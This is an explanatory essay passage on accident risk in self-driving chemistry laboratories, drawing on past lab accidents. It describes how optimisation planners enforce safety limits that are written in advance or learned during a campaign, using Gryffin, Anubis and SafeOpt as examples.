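Conventional laboratories are a poor baseline for comparison because nobody has properly measured their accidents either. According to Chemistry World's *What we need to know to make our labs safer*, even the size of the problem in academic laboratories is unknown. Buntz (2026), in *The price of a lab accident*, reports a comparison by the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, in which academic laboratories have accidents 10 to 50 times as often as the chemical industry. The width of that range suggests that the data are rough.

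Investigators have, however, studied a few severe accidents closely. In 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University was making nickel hydrazine perchlorate, an explosive, in about 100 times the amount his laboratory informally allowed. It detonated, and he lost three fingers and suffered permanent eye damage. The Safety Board found that the laboratory had no written procedure for making explosives and no written limit on the quantity. His research group had already had two near misses, including a mistaken scale-up to 30 grams that he had witnessed, but the university had not formally documented either one.

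An automated system would have blocked the batch if someone had entered the quantity limit, but the limit existed only as an understanding among colleagues.

In another accident, at the University of Hawaii in 2016, a pressurised tank exploded and Thea Ekins-Coward, a postdoctoral researcher, lost an arm. The tank held a mixture of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide for feeding bacteria, which she had been preparing for six months without an accident. The laboratory had not grounded the tank to prevent static discharges, as its manufacturer recommended. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* adds that ungrounded metal equipment had given off sparks several times the day before, and that a smaller pressure vessel had made a cracking sound when someone pressed a button on its gauge, but nobody investigated.

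### The argument that automation lowers the risk

Tobias and Wahab think self-driving laboratories could make research substantially safer overall, because people make mistakes, lose focus and get tired. Other reasons to expect this are that people are farther from the hazard, the quantities are small, and machines repeat each step exactly.

Distance from the experiment is the strongest of these points, because it protects people even when the planner has made a bad choice. In 2008, Sheri Sangji, a research assistant at UCLA, was drawing tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites in air, into a plastic syringe when the syringe came apart. Her sweater caught fire, and she died of her burns 18 days later. If a pump had been doing the same job inside a sealed enclosure, the failure would probably have damaged only equipment.

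Automated laboratories still need people. *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) credits enclosures and interlocks with reducing exposure to hazardous substances, but notes that conventional automation still depends on people to set it up, supervise it and intervene frequently. In one system from 2022 that Tobias and Wahab list, people had to dispense the liquid reagents and load the vials. Even commercial cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, employ technicians for tasks that are too hard to automate or not worth the effort. *Chemist Eye* is designed to check whether the workers present are wearing protective equipment.

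People often approach the machine because something has gone wrong. On the scale of autonomy that Tobias and Wahab use, most current self-driving laboratories need human intervention only for anomalies. A chemist might spend far fewer hours near the equipment, but a larger share of that time would involve a blocked line that may still be under pressure, or a spill of uncertain composition. Industrial robots pose the same problem. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a worker who entered a robot cell in 2018 to adjust a sensor, then had the operator restart the equipment to check the repair. He watched two cycles without trouble, but during the third he stepped into one robot's area, and its arm came down and killed him.

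Tobias and Wahab expect the small quantities to limit the scale of most incidents. They make an exception for pathogens, which can multiply after they escape. Explosives are another exception, since the earlier near miss at Texas Tech involved only 30 grams, about the weight of a slice of bread. A small reaction can also start a large fire if it ignites solvent stored nearby. University of Delaware's *Incident Involving Unattended Reaction* describes a reaction that exploded overnight in a fume hood, a ventilated cabinet for chemical work, and ignited solvent stored in the same hood. The sprinklers ran for about two and a half hours. A self-driving laboratory that uses a few drops per run may still have litres of solvent beside the machine.

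A pump delivers the same dose at any hour, while a tired student might misread a label. But the machine also repeats mistakes exactly. If someone enters the wrong concentration for a stock solution, every run that uses the solution is wrong in the same direction, whereas a person's slip might spoil only one run in fifty. The machine's error is easier to trace, and one correction removes it from all later runs. Exact repetition doesn't remove hazards that depend on chance. The researcher in Hawaii had repeated her procedure for six months, and the routine did not protect her from static electricity.

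### The argument that automation raises the risk

A chemist at the bench notices things that nobody planned to measure, such as smoke, an odd smell or a solution turning brown. *Safe-SDL* points out that conventional safety practice relies on trained chemists to recognise the early signs of a runaway reaction and act on them. An automated system detects only what it has sensors for, and responds only if someone has programmed a response.

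According to the University of Minnesota's *Unattended Operations*, a reaction is no more hazardous at night than during the day, but the risk is higher if nobody is there to monitor or adjust it. The University of Arizona counts automated processes among unattended reactions. Self-driving laboratories normally run unattended. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Operations workforce powers ORNL's autonomous science future*, a scientist at the laboratory describes how many safety questions staff had to consider because the experiments run while most people are asleep.

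Buntz describes a failure of unattended automatic equipment at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. Over Christmas 2023, a system that refilled freezers with liquid nitrogen broke down, and five days passed before anyone noticed. About 47,100 samples were lost, including irreplaceable leukaemia specimens. No planner was involved and nobody was hurt, but a self-driving laboratory depends on many devices of this kind.

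People in the lab are not a reliable safeguard. In Hawaii, they noticed the sparks and carried on. Some processes are also too fast for anyone to intervene. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash Joule heating, which makes materials with a burst of electric current and passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. Anyone close enough to smell smoke is also breathing it. Sending people away protects them but also means they can't notice problems, so whether it helps depends on how well sensors can detect those problems instead.

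Unfamiliar chemistry makes that replacement harder. The planner tends to favour settings with little data, and nobody can fit sensors for a side reaction they don't expect. *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop* (Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports that scientists at the workshop thought current AI systems are good at finding patterns but struggle with conditions outside their training data. They wanted several layers of protection around hazardous materials, including a way to shut an experiment down safely when something abnormal happens.

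Then there is the sheer number of runs. Scientific American puts the A-Lab's pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher. Automation could make each run safer and still cause more accidents, as these invented figures show:

| | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per year | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of a fire per run | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Fires per year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share of fires with someone nearby | all | 1 in 20 |
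| Fires per year with someone nearby | 0.1 | 0.05 |

In this example, the automated laboratory has a tenth as many fires per run as the manual one, but ten times as many per year. It has half as many fires per year that could injure someone. If a person were nearby for one fire in five instead of one in 20, there would be 0.2 such fires per year, twice as many as with manual work. Nobody has published the share of fires that happen with a person nearby in a real laboratory. It could easily be higher than the share of time people spend in the room, since they tend to approach the machine when it is already malfunctioning.

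### Two views of the problem, and the comparison with cars

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) argues that researchers need to make safety a top priority now, because self-driving laboratories are taking on a wider range of chemical processes. It considers accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures. The paper compares the development of these laboratories with that of other autonomous technologies and calls for safeguards as they expand. This is a position paper, and its argument rests more on where the technology is heading than on a count of past injuries. That seems reasonable, since running mild reactions without accidents would not show that the same equipment could safely handle violent ones.

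Tobias and Wahab are less worried. They describe the supervision and containment of hazardous experiments as "essentially a minor extension of traditional laboratory safety", and think the safety and security problems can be overcome. But they want people who understand each autonomous experiment to be accountable for it and to approve its plans and code, and they want AI systems to use safety information about the chemicals. They doubt that the public would accept leaving chemical and biological safety to AI alone.

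Cloud laboratories raise more concern. A mistake in AI-written code could cause a material to be mislabelled or wrongly loaded, producing noxious fumes in a building far from the scientists who designed the experiment. The scientists would be out of danger but less able to see the problem and stop it in time. The technicians on site would be exposed to the fumes, perhaps without knowing much about the reaction.

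Both papers compare self-driving laboratories to self-driving cars, a useful but imperfect analogy. A laboratory can keep people out for most of a run, while a car usually has people in or around it. But laboratories exist partly to run experiments nobody has tried, so they meet unfamiliar situations more often than cars do. Accidents involving self-driving cars are also better documented. In 2021, US regulators ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but no equivalent order covers self-driving laboratories. *Safe-SDL* suggests counting safety incidents per hour of operation, sorted by severity, which laboratories could do voluntarily.

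## Safety limits written before the experiments start

A laboratory can rule out an experiment without accident statistics if a calculation already shows it to be dangerous. It can write down a safety limit in advance and have software test every proposal against it. Such a limit is a known constraint, a test that uses only the proposed settings and classifies them as permitted or forbidden. Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications*, write the test as a function *c*(*x*), where *x* stands for all the settings in a proposal. The software can compute *c*(*x*) without measuring a yield or a pressure, so rejecting a dangerous proposal uses no chemicals and takes almost no time.

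A constraint is "known" if its limit is specified before the experiments start, even if that limit doesn't match the actual danger. If a chemist means to enter a limit of 105 °C but types 150, the software will enforce 150 °C. Limits that can only be found by experiment, such as the point at which a mixture starts to clog the tubing, need other methods.

### From single ranges to a list of permitted experiments

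The simplest known constraint is a range for each parameter, such as 25–80 °C. Planners usually need ranges to define where they search, and a chemist can easily compare a range with the rating of a tube or a heater. However, separate ranges can't exclude an unsafe combination of values that are each permitted. According to Hickman and colleagues, most planners available in 2022 assumed that every combination of permitted values was permitted. In their example, a search covers two solvents, water (boiling point 100 °C) and tetrahydrofuran (66 °C). If the user enters a single range of 10–100 °C, the planner applies it to both solvents and may propose tetrahydrofuran at 95 °C.

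A rule that links parameters removes this problem by giving each solvent its own upper limit. Such rules can also link two numbers, for example by capping the total volume of two liquids at the container's capacity.

Some combinations of chemicals are dangerous at any temperature the planner might choose, so the rule has to name the combination. For instance, DIC with Oxyma in DMF gives off hydrogen cyanide even at 20 °C. Chemists can start from a compatibility matrix, a grid that marks which pairs of chemicals must not be mixed, and fill it in from the suppliers' safety data sheets. A grid of pairs is less precise than a rule that names all three ingredients, because it would forbid DIC with Oxyma in every solvent, including the greener mixture that keeps cyanide formation low.

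The strictest form of limit is a list of permitted experiments. The software rejects anything not on the list, including experiments that ranges and rules would allow because nobody had thought of a reason to block them. Eight variables with ten values each give 100 million combinations, so a list short enough for a person to read has to come from a search with far fewer combinations.

### A rule for the runaway case

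The hypothetical reaction used earlier to explain thermal runaway needs a linked rule. Each mole per litre of reactant can heat the mixture by 111 K if no heat escapes, and decomposition becomes dangerous at 140 °C. A mixture that starts at temperature *T* (in °C) with concentration *c* (in mol/L) therefore peaks at *T* + 111*c* if the cooling fails. With a margin of 20 K below 140 °C, the rule is:

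*T* + 111*c* ≤ 120

Every proposal in this table is within the separate ranges of 25–80 °C and 0.3–0.8 mol/L, so a planner limited only by those ranges could run any of them.

| Proposal | *T* + 111*c* | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 °C, 0.6 mol/L | 117 | Permitted |
| 50 °C, 0.7 mol/L | 128 | Forbidden, though the peak is below 140 °C |
| 80 °C, 0.5 mol/L | 136 | Forbidden, though the peak is below 140 °C |
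| 60 °C, 0.8 mol/L | 149 | Forbidden |
| 80 °C, 0.8 mol/L | 169 | Forbidden |

The rule forbids about 39% of the area that the two ranges cover. The peak would exceed 140 °C in 14% of the area. The other 25% is forbidden only because of the margin, and it may contain the best conditions. At 80 °C, the highest permitted concentration falls from 0.8 to 0.36 mol/L, so a chemist who wants to run the reaction at that temperature has to use more than twice as much solvent for the same amount of reactant.

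With separate limits on temperature and concentration, the largest ranges that satisfy the linked rule everywhere are 25 to about 56 °C and 0.3 to about 0.57 mol/L. These ranges keep roughly 30% of the original area, while the linked rule itself keeps 61%.

The numbers in the rule apply only to one reaction in one solvent, so a planner that also chooses the solvent needs a version of the rule for each solvent. The pressure limit of a sealed vial is a second rule of the same form, and a proposed experiment must satisfy both.

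### How a planner obeys the rule

The planner searches for the highest acquisition score entirely on a computer, where scoring thousands of candidate settings takes little computing time. That search is the natural place to apply a known constraint.

The most direct method is to discard forbidden candidates. The planner draws settings at random from the whole space, checks each one against the safety limits and keeps those that pass. Under the runaway rule, about 61 of every 100 pass. The planner needs more draws as the permitted region shrinks, and Hickman and colleagues warn that their software becomes inefficient when less than about 1% of the space is permitted. They add that a region that small usually means the user has defined the space badly. If the permitted region is split into pieces of very different sizes, random draws may miss the smallest piece.

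The experiments a laboratory runs before the planner takes over have to follow the same rule. If the laboratory spread 15 starting experiments evenly over the two ranges without checking them, about six would break the rule.

The planner starts with random candidates and then improves them. One way is to take small steps towards a higher score, stopping at the last permitted setting when the next step would cross the limit. Sometimes the user can rewrite the problem so that forbidden settings can't be expressed. For example, if two volumes must add up to 10 ml, the planner can choose the first and calculate the second.

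Another way is to move a forbidden candidate back to the boundary. Hickman and colleagues do this in a genetic algorithm, which makes new candidates by mixing and randomly altering old ones. Suppose a permitted candidate at 40 °C and 0.5 mol/L produces a forbidden one at 80 °C and 0.7 mol/L. The software checks the point halfway between them, 60 °C and 0.6 mol/L, where *T* + 111*c* is 127. That point is also forbidden, so it replaces the forbidden candidate. The next midpoint, 50 °C and 0.55 mol/L, gives 111 and replaces the permitted candidate. The halving continues until the two points are within 1% of each other on every variable, and the software keeps the permitted one. Here it would stop at 55.6 °C and 0.578 mol/L, where the sum is 119.8. A choice like the solvent has no midpoint, so the software can use the permitted candidate's solvent.

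This correction has to happen inside the planner's search. If a separate program lowered the temperature after the planner chose it, and the planner's records still showed the original temperature, the model would learn from a result paired with the wrong temperature.

A planner that moves candidates to the boundary also runs experiments there. In the tests by Hickman and colleagues, the planner placed many of its experiments along the edge of the permitted region, especially where better results lay just beyond it. A chemist should therefore set the limit at a value the equipment can withstand repeatedly, rather than assume that most runs will stay well inside it.

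### Why a penalty is not a guarantee

A planner can subtract points from the scores of forbidden candidates instead of removing them. Suppose it subtracts half a point for every degree by which *T* + 111*c* exceeds 120. The forbidden mixture at 80 °C and 0.5 mol/L is 15.5 degrees over and has a score of 88 before the penalty. The penalty lowers its score to about 80, so the planner still chooses it over the best permitted candidate, which has a score of 78.

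A penalty of one point per degree would have prevented this, but another candidate with a higher predicted yield or a larger uncertainty bonus could still be chosen despite the penalty. The bonus can also grow during a campaign, as it did in RoboChem-Flex. A penalty guarantees that a hazardous setting is never chosen only if it is too large for any score to outweigh, which makes it equivalent to a prohibition.

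Walker, Bannock and colleagues deliberately built this tolerance into their method in *Tuning reaction products by constrained optimisation* (2017). They wanted to improve one property of a product while keeping others within chosen limits. The user sets a preferred range for each property and a maximum deviation from it. The software labels results inside the range "fully feasible" and results within the permitted deviation "semi feasible". It ranks a semi-feasible result above the best fully feasible one only if the main property is substantially better.

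This is sensible when the limit concerns something like the amount of a by-product, since a chemist may accept slightly too much of it in return for a far better yield. A vessel's pressure rating should not be traded for yield in this way. The software also calculates the penalty from measurements, so the reactor has already run the experiment that exceeded the limit by the time the penalty applies.

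### What the tests of Gryffin measured

Hickman's group added known constraints to two planners it had developed earlier. Phoenics handles continuous variables such as temperature, and Gryffin extends it to choices such as the solvent. The user supplies a short function that takes a proposed experiment and returns true or false, so the permitted region can have any shape. The group tested the constrained planners on eight artificial problems with two variables each, excluding regions such as rings, stripes and randomly placed circles. It compared them with random search, a genetic algorithm and Dragonfly, another Bayesian optimisation package, and ran each method 100 times per problem.

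All the methods obeyed the constraints but differed in how quickly they found good settings. Four of the problems had 441 possible settings each, and the constraints permitted 311 to 362 of them. Random search needed 157 to 171 experiments on average to find the best permitted setting, depending on the problem, while Gryffin needed 12 to 36 and Dragonfly 11 to 39. On the four continuous problems, Dragonfly matched or slightly outperformed Gryffin where the results changed smoothly, and Gryffin did better where they were rugged.

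The most useful finding for safety may be that random search also stayed within the constraints. The true-or-false test enforces them regardless of how well the planner chooses experiments. A laboratory can therefore replace its planner without weakening its limits, as long as the new planner runs the same test.

The group then simulated the flow synthesis that Walker's group had optimised, using a neural network trained on Walker's measurements in place of the reactor. The reaction attaches organic groups to buckminsterfullerene, a football-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms used in organic solar cells. The planner could choose a temperature between 100 and 150 °C and a flow rate of up to 200 microlitres per minute for each of two liquids. The combined flow had to stay between 10 and 310 microlitres per minute, and neither liquid could flow more than twice as fast as the other. These two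 rules leave about 40% of the flow-rate combinations that the separate ranges allow. Gryffin stayed within these limits and found cheap, high-yielding conditions faster than the other methods.

None of these flow limits had a stated safety purpose. Hickman and colleagues name safety as one reason for known constraints and mention hazardous combinations of reagents, but they present the flow limits as process constraints. Walker and colleagues had picked the reaction partly because its reagents are very stable. In the Hickman group's other chemistry example, a search for battery molecules, the constraint kept only candidates that software had rated as easy to make. The tests show that a planner can follow complicated rules efficiently, but they provide no evidence about preventing accidents.

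*Autonomous Flow Reaction Optimization Guided by NMR Spectroscopy* describes another constraint unrelated to danger, which skips experiments that could not beat the best result so far even in theory. If the goal were production rate, the skipped experiments would tend to be slow or dilute ones, which are often milder.

### Limits in three real campaigns

The drug manufacturer Cambrex and Pfizer collaborated on a reaction that couples two molecules as a step in making lotiglipron, a drug candidate. The reaction needed 3-butyn-2-ol, a reagent that can decompose dangerously when heated. Cambrex's *Thermally Hazardous 1,3-Dioxolane Coupling Reaction Made Safer by Employing Process Safety Data* reports that optimising the conditions by hand had given a good yield but a poor safety profile. The chemists then ran a statistical design of experiments that recorded both productivity and data from differential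 scanning calorimetry, which heats a small sample and measures how much heat it gives off at each temperature. Cambrex believes this was the first reported design of experiments with safety data among its outputs.

People planned these experiments and used the calorimetry to help choose the conditions. The stated aim was to balance safety and yield. Unless the chemists also set a threshold, this is weaker than a limit, because a high enough yield can justify a worse safety figure. The same measurements could supply a limit. If chemists fit an equation that links the reaction conditions to the calorimetry results, a planner can use it to check a proposed experiment before it runs, much as it can with *T* + 111*c*.

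Diazo compounds contain a pair of nitrogen atoms that readily breaks away as gas, which makes them both useful and unstable. In *Autonomous optimization of continuous-flow diazo intermediates synthesis*, Araya Vargas, Schwarzer and colleagues (2026) at the Fraunhofer Institute for Chemical Technology in Germany used Bayesian optimisation to vary settings including temperature, residence time, pressure and acid concentration for three such compounds. They set temperature and pressure limits in advance, and the platform monitored both in real time to keep them within those limits. For diazoacetonitrile, the optimiser cut the best residence time from 62 to 21 seconds and improved the overall score by 27.3%. It found the best conditions for each compound within a few hours.

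Monitoring can detect when a mixture exceeds its permitted temperature, and the equipment's design can limit the resulting harm. At the same institute, Bošković, Loebbecke and colleagues built a process that makes diazoacetonitrile and consumes it immediately, so that very little of it exists at any moment (*Safe by Design Flow Technology for Diazoacetonitrile Generation*, 2026). They also established workable ranges for solvent, temperature, residence time and pressure. Ranges like these are good ones to give a planner because each is supported by experiments.

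*Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (Attia, Grover and colleagues, 2020) provides a clear example of a permitted list. The researchers looked for a way to charge a lithium-ion battery to 80% in ten minutes without wearing it out quickly. Each protocol divides the charge into four equal parts, each with its own current. The researchers allowed nine values for the first current, eight for the second and six for the third, and the ten-minute total then determined the fourth. This would give 432 protocols, but a cap on the fourth current removed almost half, so the planner could choose from only 224. The supplement lists them all in a table short enough for a battery engineer to read in an afternoon.

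The researchers kept the voltage between 2.0 and 3.6 volts, as the manufacturer recommended. They set the current limits themselves, lowering the maximum as the battery charged so that the voltage would not reach 3.6 volts. But they deliberately exceeded the manufacturer's recommended charging current, in some protocols by more than a factor of two, because the goal was to charge the battery in ten minutes. A campaign can therefore follow the manufacturer's limit for one quantity and not for another, so a reviewer has to check each one.

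The planner tested batteries in four rounds of 48 and identified long-lasting protocols in 16 days. Testing every protocol fully would have taken about 560 days. The best protocols used fairly even, moderate currents, while those that began with the highest current had some of the shortest estimated lives. In every round, a processing error replaced one of the planner's choices with the next protocol in its ranking. Attia and colleagues expected this to have little effect on the results. The error could not have led to a forbidden experiment, because the replacement came from the same list.

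### How a written limit fails

A constraint blocks only the hazards that someone wrote into it. For example, the runaway rule alone would permit DIC and Oxyma in DMF at 20 °C. The test could catch leftovers that react in the waste bottle only if it had a record of what the bottle already holds. A list of permitted experiments may remind a reviewer of a forgotten hazard, but the reviewer still has to recognise it.

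A mistake with units can disable a rule without any visible sign. In the continuous test problems of Hickman and colleagues, every setting reaches the constraint code as a number between 0 and 1, where 0 is the bottom of its range and 1 is the top. If a chemist typed *T* + 111*c* ≤ 120 into such code, the sum could never exceed 112, and the software would permit every proposal, including 80 °C with 0.8 mol/L. Entering the temperature in kelvin would be easier to catch, because every proposal would exceed 120 and the campaign could not start. A simple precaution is to submit a few proposals that the rule should reject, and to start the campaign only if the rule rejects them all.

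The values in the software can also differ from those in the flask. Suppose a stock solution is 50% stronger than its label. The planner proposes 60 °C and 0.5 mol/L, which gives a calculated peak of 115.5 °C and passes. The flask contains 0.75 mol/L, so the peak could reach 143 °C. The 20 K margin covers a concentration error of about 0.18 mol/L, but it has to cover every other error as well. If the true heat of reaction were 250 kJ/mol instead of 200, a permitted mixture at 31 °C and 0.8 mol/L could reach 142 °C even if the stock were labelled correctly. No reasonable margin would have covered the case Etchells describes, in which a material decomposed more than 100 degrees below the published figures.

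Some rules fail because they assume that the cooling works. Before a run, software can check a rule such as "keep the mixture at or below 80 °C" only against the setpoint, and the mixture may get much hotter. Yang's *Potential Safety Hazards Associated with Pd Catalyzed Cross Coupling Reactions* describes a palladium-catalysed step that Pfizer used in making a hepatitis C drug. Its adiabatic temperature rise was 84 °C, enough to overwhelm the cooling of a pilot plant. With no cooling, a reaction like this started at 80 °C could reach 164 °C while the setpoint stayed within the limit. The chemists changed the procedure through the addition of the base triethylamine, and then ran the reaction safely on a 40 kg scale.

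The runaway rule does not need this assumption because it includes the full adiabatic rise, but it is valid only if the reaction is the only source of heat. A heater stuck on full power could take even a dilute mixture past 140 °C, and no test on the proposal would prevent it.

A limit can also be so cautious that it excludes the reaction the chemist wants. *Continuous Flow Generation of Acylketene Intermediates via Nitrogen Extrusion* describes a diazo compound that must lose its nitrogen to form the product. Thermal analysis put the onset of decomposition at 127 °C, and the chemists used that figure to choose their first reactor temperatures. The yield was 16% at 110 °C and 59% at 130 °C, and heating to 150 °C added little.

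A standard margin of 20 K below the onset would have capped this reaction at 107 °C, where the yield was probably below 16%. The decomposition was the reaction the chemists wanted, and they ran it on a small scale in a flow reactor. A general rule about onset temperatures would treat this case the same as one in which the same gas bursts a sealed vial. A chemist can write an exception in advance for a reaction this well understood. For less familiar reactions, the laboratory may have to run some experiments closer to the limit to learn how much of the margin is necessary.

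## Safety limits learned during the experiments

When a laboratory has to find a safety limit by experiment, a planner can model the limit from the results, much as it models yield. But some of those experiments will come close to the limit, and a few may cross it. Whether a planner should learn a limit this way depends on what would happen if an experiment crossed it.

### Which failures a laboratory can afford

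In constrained optimisation, only the final settings have to stay within the limits. A run that breaks a limit uses up time and material, but it also helps the planner estimate where the limit is. Safe optimisation requires every run to stay within the limits, so the planner needs strong evidence that a setting is safe before it is run.

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, sort limits by the consequences of breaking them. Breaking a feasibility constraint has no serious consequences, but breaking a safety constraint may ruin equipment or kill someone. They also define a failure budget, the number of unsafe runs allowed before a campaign has to stop. The budget can be large when a failure is only a crashed computer simulation, but many of the methods they review assume that it is zero.

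Constrained optimisation suits failures that only lose a sample, such as a film that cracks as it dries, because the planner can learn to avoid that recipe. Safe optimisation is more appropriate when a single failure can injure someone or start a fire, as when a vial of hot solvent bursts. For a clogged tube, the choice depends on what the clog would cause. If the pump stops by itself and a chemist can flush the line in ten minutes, the laboratory can tolerate several clogs, so constrained optimisation is suitable. In Sathanapally's 180 °C reaction, a clog would have removed the safety margin, which makes it a case for safe optimisation.

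An interlock can change how a failure is classified. If a pressure switch reliably cuts the heating before a vial bursts, the planner can treat the aborted run as an ordinary failure. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases under "crash constraints", where an operator or an automatic safety function may end the experiment early. All of the protection then comes from the switch. If it sticks, the vial may burst, because the planner is using a method meant for failures that do little harm.

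People have to make this classification, because a cracked film and a burst vial look the same in the planner's records.

### How a planner learns from failed runs

For constrained optimisation, the planner uses two models. One is trained on the successful runs and predicts the yield. The other is a classifier trained on every run, labelled as a success or a failure, and it estimates the probability that an untried setting will succeed. The classifier can be a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth curve to the labels, high near the successes and low near the failures. An S-shaped function then converts the curve's height into a probability.

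The planner then has to weigh this probability against the acquisition score. The three temperatures from the first section had scores of 74, 78 and 82 with κ at 2. Suppose the classifier gives these chances of success:

| Candidate | Acquisition score | Chance of success | Score × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 74 | 0.98 | 72.5 |
| 100 °C | 78 | 0.90 | 70.2 |
| 140 °C | 82 | 0.40 | 32.8 |

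Without the classifier, the planner would choose 140 °C. If it multiplies each candidate's score by its chance of success, it chooses 80 °C. It could instead choose the highest-scoring candidate whose chance of success meets a set minimum. With a minimum of 0.5 it would choose 100 °C, and with a minimum of 0.2 it would choose 140 °C.

Hickman, Tom and colleagues (2025), in *Anubis*, compared multiplication and minimum chances with several other strategies. One takes a weighted average of the score and the chance of success:

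(1 − *c*ᵗ) × score + *c*ᵗ × chance of success

Here *c* is the share of runs that have failed so far, and the user chooses the exponent *t*. If *t* is 1 and 30% of runs have failed, the chance of success gets a weight of 0.3. If failures become more common, this weight rises and the planner more strongly favors settings that are likely to succeed.

Favouring likely successes can also trap a search in a region where success is almost certain and the results are mediocre. To avoid this, the group counted every chance of success above 0.5 as 0.5 when multiplying or averaging. In the table, that change would lower the products for 80 °C and 100 °C to 37 and 39, and the planner would choose 100 °C.

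Simpler strategies need no classifier. The planner can ignore failed runs or fill in a value for each missing yield. It can, for example, use the worst result seen so far, as Wakabayashi and colleagues had done when growing films of strontium ruthenate, a metallic oxide. Their runs failed when the right crystal phase did not form, because the film's electrical resistance could not then be measured.

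### What Anubis found

The tests covered the hardest kind of feasibility limit, in which an experiment shows only whether it succeeded, and a failed experiment gives no yield. Four of the artificial problems had two continuous variables, and each strategy was run 100 times on each problem, with 100 experiments per run. Two other tests used chemical data. In one, the planner searched 1,276 possible perovskites, a family of crystals used in solar cells. Only 111 were stable enough to count as successes, and only seven of those had the desired electronic properties. In the other, it searched 270 possible drug molecules for the one that best inhibited an enzyme involved in leukaemia. About 21% of the molecules counted as impossible to make.

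| Strategy | Failed runs, artificial problems | Perovskites tried before success | Failed runs, perovskites | Drug molecules tried before success | Failed runs, drug molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28–56% | 13.6% | 90% | 50.4% | 27% |
| Ignore failures | 63–94% | 8.9% | 87% | 7.6% | 33% |
| Enter the worst result so far | 3–9% | 4.2% | 80% | 11.9% | 25% |
| Minimum chance of 0.5 | 9–50% | 4.1% | 75% | 10.9% | 28% |
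| Minimum chance of 0.8 | 7–16% | 5.8% | 79% | 16.2% | 20% |

Ignoring failures did worse than random choice on the artificial problems because the failures left the model unchanged, so the planner kept proposing the same failing settings. This could not happen in the searches through lists of molecules and materials, where the software never repeated a candidate. Assigning each failure the worst result so far gave the fewest failures on three of the four artificial problems, but it slowed the search when the best setting lay near the limit. The assigned value also lowered the predictions for good settings nearby.

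Hickman and colleagues recommend moderate caution for general use, such as requiring a chance of success of at least 0.5. In the perovskite search, this strategy needed to test about 52 candidates on average, of which about 39 failed. They report that it avoided about 180 failed experiments, but their averages imply only about 60 fewer failures than with a planner that ignored failures.

In the drug search, the planner with the lower failure rate had more failures in total. When the planner required at least a 0.8 chance of success, 20% of its runs failed, compared with 33% when it ignored failures. But it needed about 44 runs to find the best molecule with this requirement and about 21 without it, which works out to around nine failures with it and seven without. A laboratory worried about wear on its equipment should compare the expected failures in a whole campaign as well as the rate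 per run.

All of these experiments ran on a computer, using artificial functions or existing data. In the drug search, chemists had attempted only 96 of the 270 molecules, and a statistical model supplied the outcomes for the rest.

### Why this does not suit dangerous failures

Hickman and colleagues assume that failures are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic", and they explicitly set safe optimisation aside. Their practical advice goes slightly beyond that assumption, because they count the preparation of dangerous substances among the most inconvenient failures. For that group they recommend a minimum chance of success close to 0.8, which allows the planner to run an experiment with an estimated one-in-five chance of failing. That risk could be reasonable if the substance would damage a detector, but not if it would explode.

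The classifier has too little data to estimate a probability as high as 0.999, so raising the minimum to that figure would not solve the problem. By the 3/*n* rule given earlier, 40 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 7.5%, assuming the runs are equally risky. The probabilities for untried settings also depend on how far the model treats a success at one setting as evidence about neighbouring settings. If the laboratory has never had a failure, the classifier has no evidence of where failures begin.

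Recording only whether each run succeeded or failed leaves out warning signs. Suppose a vial bursts at 10 bar. A run that reached 2 bar and a run that reached 9.9 bar both count as successes, although the second nearly burst the vial. With a pressure reading for each run, a model could detect the rise, and the laboratory could stop well before 10 bar. Safe optimisation therefore needs a measurable quantity that worsens gradually before harm occurs. For hazards without one, such as a shock-sensitive solid that detonates without warning, the laboratory has to rely on limits written in advance.

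### How SafeOpt expands a safe set

Computer scientists use the term "safe exploration" for the general problem of how a system can learn by trial and error without making a disastrous trial. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns in this way, were using the term by 2008. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, brought the problem into a wider discussion of accidents in AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises that paper's example of a cleaning robot that tries out faster ways to mop but must not push the mop into an electrical outlet.

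*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known method for safe Bayesian optimisation. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter and colleagues, 2015) proposed a related method for learning about a system without searching for its best setting, and derived an upper bound on the probability of failure.

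SafeOpt starts from one or more settings that people already know to be safe. For a new reaction, this might be a dilute mixture near room temperature that a chemist has run by hand. A Gaussian process then models the safety measure and gives each setting *x* a lower and an upper bound:

lower(*x*) = μ(*x*) − βσ(*x*)

upper(*x*) = μ(*x*) + βσ(*x*)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the safety measure, not the yield, and a larger β makes the bounds more conservative. Uncertainty raises a setting's acquisition score, but it also reduces the lower bound, which makes the setting harder to approve.

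To approve settings that nobody has tried, SafeOpt also needs a number *L*, the most that the safety measure can change for each unit of distance between two settings. The software certifies an untried setting *x*′ as safe if there is some setting *x* in the current safe set for which

lower(*x*) − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ threshold

*L* × distance is the largest possible drop in the safety measure between the two settings. If the measure would still be above the threshold after that drop, the software adds *x*′ to the safe set. The equipment can then run *x*′, and the result may allow the software to certify settings farther away.

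Within the safe set, the planner has to choose between improving the result and enlarging the set. SafeOpt considers two groups of settings. Potential maximisers might still give the best result, judging by their upper bounds. Expanders would certify at least one new setting as safe if their measurement matched its upper bound. SafeOpt runs whichever setting in either group has the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds. Early in a campaign, this tends to be a setting at the edge of the safe set.

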